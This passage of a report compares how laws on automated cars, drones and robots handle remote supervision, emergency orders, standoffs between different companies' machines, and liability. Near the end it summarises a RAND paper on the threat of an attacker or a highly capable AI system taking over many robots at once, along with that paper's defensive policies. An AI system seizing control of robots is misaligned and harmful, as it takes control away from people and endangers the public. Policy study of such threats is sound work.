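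*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the January draft, whose central requirement is that an automated vehicle drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This could in principle cover standoffs, because a competent driver who met another car in a narrow street would eventually reverse. But authorities will approve one type of vehicle at a time, so they may never test two companies' cars together.

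The UN text refers to remote support or control 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of a working paper. Remote termination disables a car's automated driving until somebody lifts the order. In an October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the UK proposed distinguishing remote termination from three other activities. These are remote fleet management, where staff observe cars without driving them; remote assistance, where they give a car information while it continues to drive itself; and remote driving, where they take over. The UK also suggested possible new requirements for what a car must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, a risk that San Francisco's power cut illustrated.

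Police officers and other people directing traffic have a clearer role. UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for cars to have strategies for detecting and following these people's instructions to do things such as pull over, move out of the way or avoid a road. The company may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. An officer at a junction could therefore supervise cars from several companies at once, but only after arriving.

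Regulators also plan to monitor cars after approval, but common safety indicators can miss interference completely. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One was time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. It separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But two cars in a standoff have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite, which would count as perfectly safe.

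The United States has no federal approval scheme like the one in Regulation 185. In July 2026, NHTSA warned companies that an automated vehicle that can't interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public, and called them to meetings by the end of the month to present solutions. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials in cities such as San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that the cars' performance, particularly Waymo's, was "backsliding". On July 31, the agency also began work on voluntary guidance. The planned topics include emergency responders, remote assistance and work zones, but none is specifically about encounters between automated vehicles. The public can comment until July 31, 2027.

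California has long required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator that transmits the car's location and status and lets the operator talk to passengers if something goes wrong. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began on July 1, 2026, also requires a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a device in each car that lets them speak to a remote operator. Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

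The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. In conditions like those in San Francisco on July 4, three days after the duty began, a car with no phone signal might never receive the instruction, and one stuck in a jam couldn't follow it. The law also doesn't assign anyone to coordinate the departure, so if three companies receive the same message, all their cars may head for the same exit.

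China's planned standard deals most directly with the loss of a supervisor. The draft submitted for approval, completed on June 16, 2026, requires a car to follow a reasonable control strategy on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the standard was still going through approval ten days later. It is to be mandatory and to add detail to the UN rules for cars at automation levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept stopping in an expressway lane, as happened in Wuhan, as a reasonable strategy.

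### Drones

Drone law also focuses on individual pilots and aircraft. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for each flight, as Perlo and colleagues explain, and pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones must pass theoretical and practical courses. The UK requires drones to be able to land safely if they lose communication. The US requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, so others can find out where a drone is but not its planned route.

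The EU has added a second layer called U-space, under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023. A member state can designate airspace as U-space, where drone operators must use a certified service provider. The provider must identify the drones, inform operators about nearby traffic and authorise each flight. It may accept a flight plan only if the plan doesn't overlap in space and time with another authorised flight in the same airspace, even one operated by a different company. Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority, and providers process other requests in the order they arrive.

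As a supervisor, the provider can refuse a flight, but it doesn't steer drones already in the air. Operators who receive a traffic warning must act themselves to avoid a collision. Where a state also requires conformance monitoring, the provider must warn nearby operators and other providers when a drone strays from its plan. Refusing flights in advance rarely causes deadlock, because a drone waiting on the ground doesn't block anyone's airspace.

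In the United States, the FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight that would replace many individual approvals. An operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's flights as a whole, while flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft, usually without flying them by hand. In busier airspace, operators would have to use FAA-approved data services to compare their flight plans with those of other operators before take-off and to monitor whether their drones follow the plans. Pilots' groups objected to a provision that would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The final terms may differ from the proposal.

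### Does the law regulate machines one at a time?

This common criticism is roughly right about factory robots and wrong about drones in U-space.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who supervises | Main power | Different operators' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | A person | Stop, start or move a machine to safety | Mostly treated as obstacles |
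| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption | Largely undefined | Disable automated driving | Covered only by the general driving standard |
| California's Assembly Bill 1777 | In force | Company staff and emergency officials | Order fleets out of an area | Covered when officials clear an area |
| EU U-space | In force where states designate airspace | Service providers and remote pilots | Refuse overlapping flights | Covered |
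| US Part 108 | Terms from the August 2025 proposal | Flight coordinators and data services | Compare plans before take-off | Covered in busier airspace |

Road law has always covered encounters between vehicles too, through rules such as giving way. But it gives each driver a separate duty and requires nobody to check that the duties are compatible, so four cars can get stuck when each gives way to the one on its right. In U-space, a provider must compare the flight plans and reject one if they conflict.

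This is partly because a state can keep a drone on the ground until its route is clear, whereas a licensed car can normally enter any public road. A city could still require reservations in a few places where robotaxis crowd together, such as airport pick-up areas.

None of these sets of rules fully covers small delivery robots. The Machinery Regulation covers road vehicles that have no EU vehicle law of their own, but not the risks of driving on public roads. UN expert groups concluded in 2026 that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need to be considered as future vehicle categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For now, mostly national or local rules apply when two companies' delivery robots meet while crossing a street.

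### Would stricter rules help?

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing law is insufficient for "embodied AI", AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world. Current rules work best for machines with a fixed domain, such as cars on roads. The Machinery Regulation forbids machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. No certification process yet covers a general-purpose robot that might work in a home in the morning and a shop in the afternoon. Laboratories that test materials and locks aren't equipped to evaluate such a robot, and they have few benchmarks to use.

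They also find the rules vague about what happens after a sale. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times to keep it safe, but it is unclear whether this means intervening live or sending a software update, and who should do it. Liability is unclear too, since the owner, the manufacturer and whoever last updated the software may all have contributed to an accident, and a collision between two companies' robots doubles the number of parties who may be responsible.

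Their example about data retention is weaker. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep certain safety data for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. They call this contradictory, but a company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both.

Their remedies include mandatory safety certificates, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and clearer liability. They also want research on groups of machines, and mention a swarm that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself, which is a useful warning for anyone designing a program to break deadlocks. Certificates for individual robots wouldn't prevent such an accident, so the proposal to extend standards to whole swarms is more relevant here. Recorders would also help if they saved data after long stops as well as after accidents.

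*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, addresses a different danger, that an attacker or a highly capable AI system takes over many robots at once. Several of its sample policies would also reduce ordinary interference. Robots would carry receivers for keep-away signals, broadcast their location and status to people and robots nearby, and give authorised people a secure way to direct them away from hazards. A malfunctioning robot would follow a fixed order of priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair.

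Some of these policies would clash if a government adopted them all. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised control sources, with few exceptions. A robot under that ban couldn't receive another robot's status broadcast unless the law made an exception for such broadcasts. The law could limit that exception to short messages in a fixed format.

Vermeer and colleagues are doubtful about restricting what robots can do. They find few if any broad restrictions without a real economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands, such as moving freely and handling objects, also make it useful. A ban also needs agreement that it is necessary. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of robots, and manufacturers could satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues therefore favour limits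 that depend on the setting, and robots with only the abilities their jobs require. These doubts apply less to traffic rules. A requirement to broadcast a position or obey a stop signal barely reduces a robot's usefulness, and an inspector can test it from outside.

Industry's main objection is that rules conflict. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents robotaxi and driverless lorry companies, has long called for a single US framework in place of differing state laws. The UN rules have a similar aim, and the international carmakers' association welcomed the drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The objection is strong for vehicle design, because a company can't sensibly build different brakes for each state. It is weaker for an order to clear a street, which has to come from somebody who knows what is happening there, though a common message format would save companies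 work.

The Senate investigation into remote assistance found that companies also resist disclosure. They have a reasonable interest in protecting their software, but they could confidentially tell a regulator how often their cars request help and how long they wait for an answer on the worst days.
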